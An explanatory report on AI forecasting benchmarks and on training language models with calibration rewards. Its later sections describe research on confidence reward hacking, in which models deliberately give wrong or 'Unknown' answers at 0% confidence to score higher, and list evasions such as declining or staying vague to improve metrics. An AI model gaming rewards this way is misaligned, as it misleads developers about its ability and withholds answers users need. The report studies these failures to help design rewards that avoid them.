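Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and data series, such as share prices from Yahoo Finance or records of violence from the conflict database ACLED. The other half are "market questions", taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people already forecast them.

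The organisers build each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due. They record the price of each market question on that day, and most entrants see it in their prompt. The institute runs standard models itself, some with the price and some without. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that outside teams have also entered systems since October 2025, with any tools, extra training or mix of models they like.

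Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so a good score may only reflect an easy batch. On the main leaderboard, the institute corrects for this on market questions by subtracting the score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

> adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their settled market questions, and the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, which is negative because they did better than the market. For models that were not given market prices, the institute estimates difficulty from the entrants' results, so a question counts as hard if nearly everyone did badly on it.

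The leaderboard then shows a Brier Index, where higher is better:

> Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the market's average Brier score over all settled market questions, and adding it puts the adjusted score back on the usual scale. In August 2026 it was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters an index of 75.6. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that a perfect forecaster would get 100 and one who always answered 50% would get 50. An entrant's overall score is the plain average of its market and dataset scores.

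### How FutureEval works

FutureEval's main tournament is for bots that developers build to forecast autonomously. It runs every four months with $50,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Metaculus reports that 173 bots answered 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 season. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. Some questions needed a single probability, while others needed probabilities for several answers or for a range of numbers.

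Ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus also answered 99 of these questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It picked the bots by their results on the other questions, because picking the winners on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. On yes/no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

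Metaculus ranks individual entrants by peer scores, which are based on the logarithmic score. For a yes/no question, the formula is:

> peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p among the other forecasters)

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A positive score means the forecaster did better than the others, however hard the question was. A head-to-head score is the same score calculated against one opponent. Suppose the professionals give an event a 90% chance and the bots give it 80%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about −12. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about +69.

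Metaculus adds up each bot's peer scores instead of averaging them. A bot that answers only a few questions may get a high average by luck, and adding up the scores gives developers a reason to have their bots answer more. In spring 2026, one bot had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions.

### From a clear loss to a near tie

This table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the professionals, from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

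| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means that when the professionals gave 50% to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 41%. At a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 49.9%. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be noise, but the further gain in summer could easily be chance.

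The summer p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could really be around six points better. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which the averages don't show. The logarithmic score can produce this pattern because it penalizes confident errors heavily.

Individual professionals kept a clearer lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. One explanation is that combining forecasts helps bots more than people, perhaps because individual bots are noisier. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, compared with −1.25 for the ten-bot team. But adding more bots did not keep helping, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

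ForecastBench followed a similar course. Early in 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that the systems would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16 for both). The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

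Cassi's system was also the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By 11 August its index was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. Their Brier scores differed by less than 0.005, and the 95% interval for each score was about 0.034 wide, so the ranking is weak evidence that Cassi's system forecasts better.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on one leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from Preseen, a forecasting company de Neufville works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. De Neufville still compares such tournaments to exhibition matches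 and doesn't take them as proof that bots are people's equals.

### Plain models and built systems

Most of the top entrants are not models in the form that the public uses. To compare the models themselves, Metaculus runs its own bots with one shared prompt, which contains the question, its resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. The model must then write down:

- how much time is left
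- what will happen if nothing changes
- one scenario that leads to "no"
- one scenario that leads to "yes"

The prompt also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time. So even these "plain" models get help with research and reasoning that an ordinary user might not think to provide.

Such simple bots used to do very well. One built on OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and one built on o3 came second the next quarter. In spring 2026 none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten, and only one, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. After surveying bot makers about the autumn 2025 season, Metaculus concluded that the system around the model matters much more once everyone uses leading models. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models were only about six months behind specialised forecasters.

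The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research at once. According to its developer, it searches the news, calls several tools for longer research, and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question. It then makes several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus repeats this description but warns against attributing the bot's success to any part of it.

Cassi's entry on ForecastBench breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for current information, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. xAI's much simpler system gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and access to web search, X search and a programming tool, then averaged eight forecasts. Early in 2026 the two systems were tied for second place behind the superforecasters, so a system could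 reach that rank without an elaborate pipeline. Both systems research the question and reduce noise by combining several forecasts.

Bots can also do more research than people. De Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

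### A human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench's superforecasters gave their answers in a single round in July 2024. The public data from that round cover 40 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, according to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, argues in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed set of human forecasts.

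Good Judgment also thinks the snapshot understates how well people can forecast, because the superforecasters worked largely alone, had many questions and little time, and hardly updated their answers. About eight superforecasters answered each question, while even Good Judgment's basic paid jobs use at least 16, who also discuss their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its description of the 2024 round is specific, and the institute acknowledges that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time.

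FutureEval addresses this objection better than any statistical adjustment could, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In July, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmarks fresh and cited the professionals' large lead. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, which Metaculus published in September, showed that this lead had almost disappeared in the spring results. However, FutureEval doesn't show how superforecasters would do after a long discussion, because its professional team's forecast is also a median of separate forecasts.

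The ForecastBench comparison may also be unfair to the models. When the Forecasting Research Institute released an earlier update, a commenter objected that it compared a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts. Entries that combine several models, such as Cassi's, largely avoid this problem.

Scores from different months are also hard to compare. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The questions in the overall pool had become harder for the market, which raised C. The same C enters every score, so this doesn't affect the rankings, but comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would be a mistake.

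The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would remove much of this dispute, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Data questions and small samples

Dataset questions suit machines because they reward looking up many numbers and working out base rates. The institute agrees, so it treats market questions as the better test of the judgment people use on new, one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, two months before the broader parity claim.

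Good Judgment replies that many market questions are also data questions. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about conflicts or emerging risks on which little data exists. FutureEval's results partly fit this objection. In spring, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions but lost by 2.51 on 63 yes/no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice ones. Metaculus cautions that these samples are too small for firm conclusions.

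The human sample on ForecastBench is also small. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had settled, and those 57 count for as much in their overall score as 521 dataset questions. It takes hundreds of questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%, so 57 can't separate two strong forecasters. The AI systems in the current comparison also answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters, so no one can compare the two groups question by question.

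### Copying the market price

An entrant given a market price can score well by repeating it. The institute noticed this in its own results for GPT-4.5, which Good Judgment quotes. The model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of 122 matched the price exactly.

Dominus used ForecastBench's public data, with more than 420,000 settled forecasts, to calculate how well an entrant could score by copying market prices. An entrant that submitted every price it was shown would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions in August. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below that level. The institute's own models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which was still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

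Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and found 442 significantly worse than the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, none reliably better. This comparison is harsher than *The Copier Line* sometimes suggests, because the test relies on the adjusted score, which depends on the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompts and somewhat more accurate, so an entrant could score worse than the newer price and still have improved on the one it saw.

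Copying doesn't explain the results at the top. Cassi's index was 5.7 points above that of an entrant that copied the prompt, and 4.3 points above what it would have got by submitting the price on the due date. The superforecasters were 4.7 and 3.3 points above those two levels. Only these two entries came close to showing a real advantage over the market. Dominus tested them without the correction, reasoning that other people had already singled them out, and got p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters.

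The superforecasters saw prices too, and at least one explained an answer by writing that the market price seemed about right. Using a price is a sensible way to forecast. Cassi's system compares its own forecast with the market's and has a model reconsider any large disagreement, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01 in the entry that Bastani and colleagues describe. But the score is hard to interpret because it combines the entrant's own analysis with what traders already knew.

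In a *Financial Times* test summarised by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast Federal Reserve decisions about as well as the market. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100% while the market probability stayed in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgment, particularly when the market probability was also high.

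### How good the crowds are

A market price is a demanding benchmark. In October 2026, *PNAS* published a study of about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The questions covered twelve subject areas, over periods from hours to years. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the study's abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

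The crowds were less reliable in some important areas. Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University found that the crowds overestimated the chance of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections, according to Blizovsky's (2026) Hebrew report on the study, *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*. A model that copied market prices would copy these errors. If the pattern held, a forecaster that corrected them could beat the market without knowing anything about the particular event.

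A crowd can also be well calibrated without knowing much about individual questions, since always giving the base rate would make it calibrated. On ForecastBench, market prices carry a lot of information. Their average Brier score is 0.077, far below the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. But about half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so many were nearly settled when entrants saw them. Dominus found that entrants did best relative to the market on questions where the market price was closest to 50%.

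### From a tournament rank to an everyday answer

A high rank is good evidence that a system can find and weigh information about events it could not have memorized. The rank reflects the whole system, including its searches, repeated forecasts and instructions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether interest rates will fall usually gets one answer from one model, perhaps without a search. Even if that model also powers a winning bot, its answer may be much worse than the bot's.

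Tournament questions also come with a deadline and resolution criteria, and the entrant has to supply a probability. On ForecastBench, the institute counts a missing forecast as 50% and lists only models that answer at least 95% of the questions. In conversation, a model can leave out the probability, avoid the hard part of a question or choose which claims to make. A tournament doesn't measure those choices, so a system that forecasts well in a tournament may still be vague in conversation.

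The average can also hide subjects on which forecasts are poor. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Williams reports that Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. A single event given a 5% chance would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Alexander describes repeated errors in the same direction. On such questions, a system can match the experts simply because they are wrong too.

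To learn whether tournament skill carries over to ordinary answers, evaluators could ask a model everyday questions about the same events, without asking for a probability. They would then extract the claims from its replies and score them once the outcomes are known. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval tests models this way.

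## Training models on their scores

Developers can use scores to train a model as well as to rank finished systems in a tournament. Once a question has settled, a scoring formula compares the model's answer with the outcome to give a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards answers with higher rewards. Nobody has to write good forecasts for the model to imitate. The scores usually improve, but the improvement can come from better knowledge, from lower stated confidence or, under some rewards, from giving up on the question.

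### One round of training

The model answers the same question several times, and each answer contains written reasoning and a final probability. The training program scores each probability against the outcome and compares it with the rest of the group:

> advantage = reward for this answer − average reward in the group

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model forecasts 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better:

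| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average if such events happen 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

On a single question, training favours the boldest forecast in the right direction, even if it was a lucky guess. It favours forecasts near the true frequency only over many similar questions. If the true frequency is 30%, forecasts of 20% and 40% get the same average reward because they are equally far from it. The reward also doesn't depend on the reasoning, so training reinforces a bad argument if it ends in a good number.

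Many training programs then divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event's true probability is 30% and the model has sampled only forecasts of 10% and 30%. If the event happens, 30% scores better by 0.32, and if it doesn't, 10% scores better by 0.08. On average, the honest forecast of 30% scores better by 0.04. But the division makes the two gaps equal, and because 10% scores better seven times out of ten, training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues leave out the division to keep the reward tied to the scoring rule.

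### Settled events as training data

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on questions about real events. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date, and later events supplied the answers, so nobody had to label the data by hand. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters, on questions from Metaculus and on questions the researchers constructed.

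Those forecasts were probabilities for stated events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster, a model that also has to come up with the answer, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. The researchers preferred open-ended questions because a guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time, so training on yes/no questions often reinforces bad reasoning.

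The researchers had one language model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and another filter them, which left 52,183. More than 40% of the questions selected as the best from their article contained the answer, although the prompt warned against this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for clues in the wording. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only the leaked answers.

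The finished model, built on Qwen3-8B, answered 33% of 302 test questions correctly. It did better than the far larger GPT-OSS-120B on a score that combines accuracy and confidence. Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting, such as the factual questions in SimpleQA.

A model's average score can improve because it becomes less confident in wrong answers or because it finds right ones, and two published examples show one of each. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through, it gave South Korea 60%, and later it gave China 30%. That answer was still wrong, but the penalty had fallen from 0.72 to 0.09. Another question asked who would give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitors. The model went from 95% confidence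 in the wrong cabinet member to 70% in the right one, Marco Rubio, after identifying that the question concerned the Secretary of State.

### Five scoring rules and one forecaster

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule matters. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 questions, with eight answers per question in each round, and changed only the reward. The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether the March 2026 report would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in US consumer prices.

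Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score and two rules from the "beta" family, which let a designer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. All five rules are proper, so in theory each rewards the same honest forecast.

The researchers tested each model on 965 other questions, with five answers to each. They also estimated how much of each improvement came from lower bias, lower noise and more information. The last three columns give these estimates as percentages of the untrained model's Brier score:

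| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
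| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

For the Brier-trained model, information accounts for 3.7 points of the 9.9-point gain, or a little over a third. For the model trained on the logarithmic score, it accounts for about an eighth, although the two models have practically the same Brier score. All the models read the same articles, so "information" here means that a model's forecasts follow the outcomes more closely given the same evidence, which is a real gain in skill.

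In four of the five models, most of the gain came from lower bias, which requires much less insight. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and training moved many forecasts towards low probabilities. A developer could have achieved part of this gain by lowering the untrained model's numbers with a fixed formula. What the models learned may also be specific to questions drawn from the news, which often ask whether something dramatic will happen soon.

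The five-way comparison rests on one training run per rule, so some of the differences are due to chance. When the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic training three times each, the Brier reward's apparent advantage in discrimination disappeared. The average AUROC was 0.7395 for both, and the logarithmic reward had a slightly better average Brier score. The repeated runs confirmed that the Brier-trained models had more information and more noise, which makes them better for someone who averages several answers. The logarithmic reward is better for someone who acts on a single answer.

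Another complication is that the models did not all use the same amount of computing, because their answers ranged from about 360 tokens with the spherical reward to 2,700 with Beta(8,8). Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that such training works. The other two, including Tetlock, are academics.

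### Training a model to answer and to state its confidence

In question answering, developers usually reward a model only for being right. A lucky guess then earns as much as a certain answer, and a confident error costs no more than a tentative one. Damani and colleagues therefore added the Brier score to the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence c, it earns:

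> reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, −c² if it is wrong

The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then analyzes what might be wrong with the answer, and finally states its confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores −0.01.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and on six unfamiliar sets of questions:

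| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, rewarded only for being right | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, rewarded only for being right | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
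| Unfamiliar tasks, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The ordinarily trained model gave almost all its HotpotQA answers a confidence of 90% to 100%, whether or not they were right. RLCR removed nearly all of this calibration error, and its small loss of accuracy could be due to chance. It was slightly better calibrated than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge the first one's answers, which takes more compute and had a calibration error of 0.07.

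Much of the improvement came from lower stated confidence. If the ordinarily trained model had given 63% confidence for every answer, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.23, even though a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR reached 0.21. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model had learned to give lower confidence to its wrong answers. Sampling several answers to a question and weighting each vote by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote.

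Giving the ordinarily trained model the same instructions to examine its doubts lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the instructions alone do not explain these results. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis. The benefit was much smaller with Qwen3-8B, where RLCR lowered the error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23.

### What carries over to unfamiliar questions

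The average for unfamiliar tasks hides large differences between them:

| Test | RLCR accuracy | Calibration error, rewarded only for being right | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
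| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model was much worse calibrated than the ordinary one. Damani and colleagues point out that the ordinary model was confident about everything, which suited a test where it was right about 90% of the time. That is a fair explanation of the ordinary model's low calibration error, but not of the RLCR model's high one. Only 8.7% of the RLCR model's answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.087 of its calibration error of 0.30, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

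On SimpleQA, the model was instead mostly overconfident, stating far more confidence than its 12.1% accuracy justified. It was underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on very hard ones, as if it had carried over a middling confidence from training and only partly adjusted it. Its stated confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones on CommonsenseQA, with an AUROC of 0.73. Someone with a few marked examples from that test could therefore correct the numbers, but a user who sees only "60%" on an easy question could not.

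The researchers also checked whether the model gave high confidence to answers that can't both be correct, as in the consistency checks for forecasters. On HotpotQA, its confidences in different answers to the same question added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar questions the total was often above 100%, but the excess was smaller than the ordinary model's.

### When a wrong answer pays

RLCR's reward has two parts, and the balance between them matters. Suppose a developer cares more about calibration and multiplies the Brier penalty by k. A model that has probability p of answering correctly, and honestly states that probability, can expect:

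> p × [1 − k(1 − p)²] + (1 − p) × [−kp²]
>
> = p − k × [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²]
>
> = p − kp(1 − p)

The model can also give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state 0% confidence. Its reward is then 0, because it gets no credit for correctness and no penalty for its confidence, which was exactly right.

With k = 1, an honest attempt earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is never less than 0. With k = 2, it earns p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 1/2, so the model scores higher by failing on purpose on every question it would probably get wrong. For any k above 1, failing on purpose scores higher whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 4, that includes every question the model is less than 75% likely to get right.

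The table gives the best expected reward for an honest attempt. Wherever the figure is negative, a deliberate wrong answer pays more:

| Chance of being right | Right answer minus Brier penalty (k = 1) | Right answer minus twice the penalty (k = 2) | Right answer plus logarithmic score | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
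| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They trained small models with each kind of reward to see whether it happens in practice. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B on their version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed:

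| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answer minus Brier penalty (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answer minus twice the penalty (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answer plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The relative loss grew with difficulty, as the formula predicts, although the loss in percentage points was largest on medium questions. With k = 1, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Training on only the Brier or logarithmic score reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets in the study.

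A developer who watched only the calibration figures would miss this. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its Brier score and calibration error were both 0, the best possible, but its accuracy was also 0. Training only the analysis and the stated confidence, without rewarding changes to the answer, kept accuracy at 62.0%. The resulting model was fairly well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.08, but with an AUROC of 0.53, it could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

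Models don't always exploit a flawed reward. With k = 2, Tan and colleagues found total collapse on DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems, but almost no change on BigMath, another maths set. Damani and colleagues combined correctness with the logarithmic score in a toy task of predicting random draws, and the model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the same reward had 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of failing deliberately. Neither team can say exactly when a model will learn to exploit such a reward. Training can reinforce only what a model happens to try, so this may depend partly on how often it gives up early in training.

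The partial cases are probably more dangerous in practice. A model that abandons only its hardest questions may still become more accurate on average during training, and Tan and colleagues warn that developers may not notice the problem. Late in training, their model sometimes abandoned a question by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a reader could easily mistake for honest doubt.

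### The condition for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards never make failure profitable. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If both are smooth functions, the reward is safe exactly when:

> f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c for every c between 0 and 1
>
> this common value is never positive
>
> f(0) ≥ g(0)

Under the equation, a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The sign rule means higher confidence never reduces the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The last line requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when the model states almost no confidence. Strictly, f(0) and g(0) are the values the rewards approach as confidence falls to zero.

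For a correctness reward with k times the Brier penalty, both sides of the equation equal −2k, so the reward favors honest confidence for any positive k. But f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so the last line holds only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest value allowed. The logarithmic score fails the test at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. It can pass if it is scaled down and stated confidence is kept away from 0% and 100%. In the experiments, training with a version designed for confidences between about 0.5% and 99.5% produced models as accurate as ordinary training did.

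The theorem allows developers to punish overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Brier's formula penalizes a confidence that is ten points too high and one that is ten points too low equally. Other safe rewards punish one more than the other, and in most of the experiments the models leaned in the expected direction. A developer can therefore make a model more cautious or bolder without breaking any of the three conditions.

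A reward can meet the theorem's three conditions and still work badly. The reward that penalised overconfidence most, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, meets them, but the model trained with it answered 33% of easy DeepMath questions correctly, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The theorem shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, but a training run of limited length may not reach it.

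### A safe reward that barely rewards trying

Even k = 1 gives a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. If the model has a 5% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected score of p², or 0.0025, barely more than the 0 it gets for giving up. Noise in training can easily hide such a small difference.

The OpenForecaster team ran into this problem with real forecasts, many of which deserve low confidence. With the same reward as RLCR, their model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of samples. They then added a second point for a right answer, which is equivalent to k = 1/2. This makes the expected reward p + p², so an attempt with a 5% chance of success is worth 0.0525, 21 times its value under the original reward. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that accuracy rose further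 than with the original reward, and that the combined score for accuracy and confidence was just as good. The original reward therefore caused many of the earlier "Unknown" answers, since the model could make useful guesses on some of those questions.

Rewarding accuracy alone was no solution, because it left the model so overconfident that it scored worse than one that always stated 0%.

A model that is allowed several answers can also keep its less likely guesses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient who has a fever and is coughing blood, for example, the model might put tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. With three answers, this is equivalent to k = 1/3 for each, which is well inside the safe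 range.

The trained model lists several candidate answers with separate probabilities, which shows a reader more of the possible answers. On a set of medical cases, it named an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 when the researchers sampled an ordinary RLCR model three times, and it used less than half as many tokens. But someone who read only its first answer was worse off on these cases, because that answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer improved from 27% to 48%.

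## Caution, vagueness and silence as ways to a better score

A model's score can improve because the model knows more or because it commits to less. It can decline a question, answer only the easy ones, make few or trivial claims, or speak so vaguely that nobody can settle what it claimed. Each evasion improves some common measure, so evaluators need another measure to expose it:

| Evasion | What it improves | What exposes it |
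|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | Errors per question | Coverage, the share of questions answered |
| Answering only easy questions | Accuracy of the answers given | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
| Making few or trivial claims | Share of claims with support | Number of distinct, relevant facts supplied |
| Speaking vaguely | Errors per claim | Specificity, or how many possibilities a claim rules out |

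Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right when it answers all of them. If it answers only the 20 easiest and gets 19 right, its error rate drops from 30% to 5%. But its coverage falls to 20%, and users get 51 fewer correct answers.

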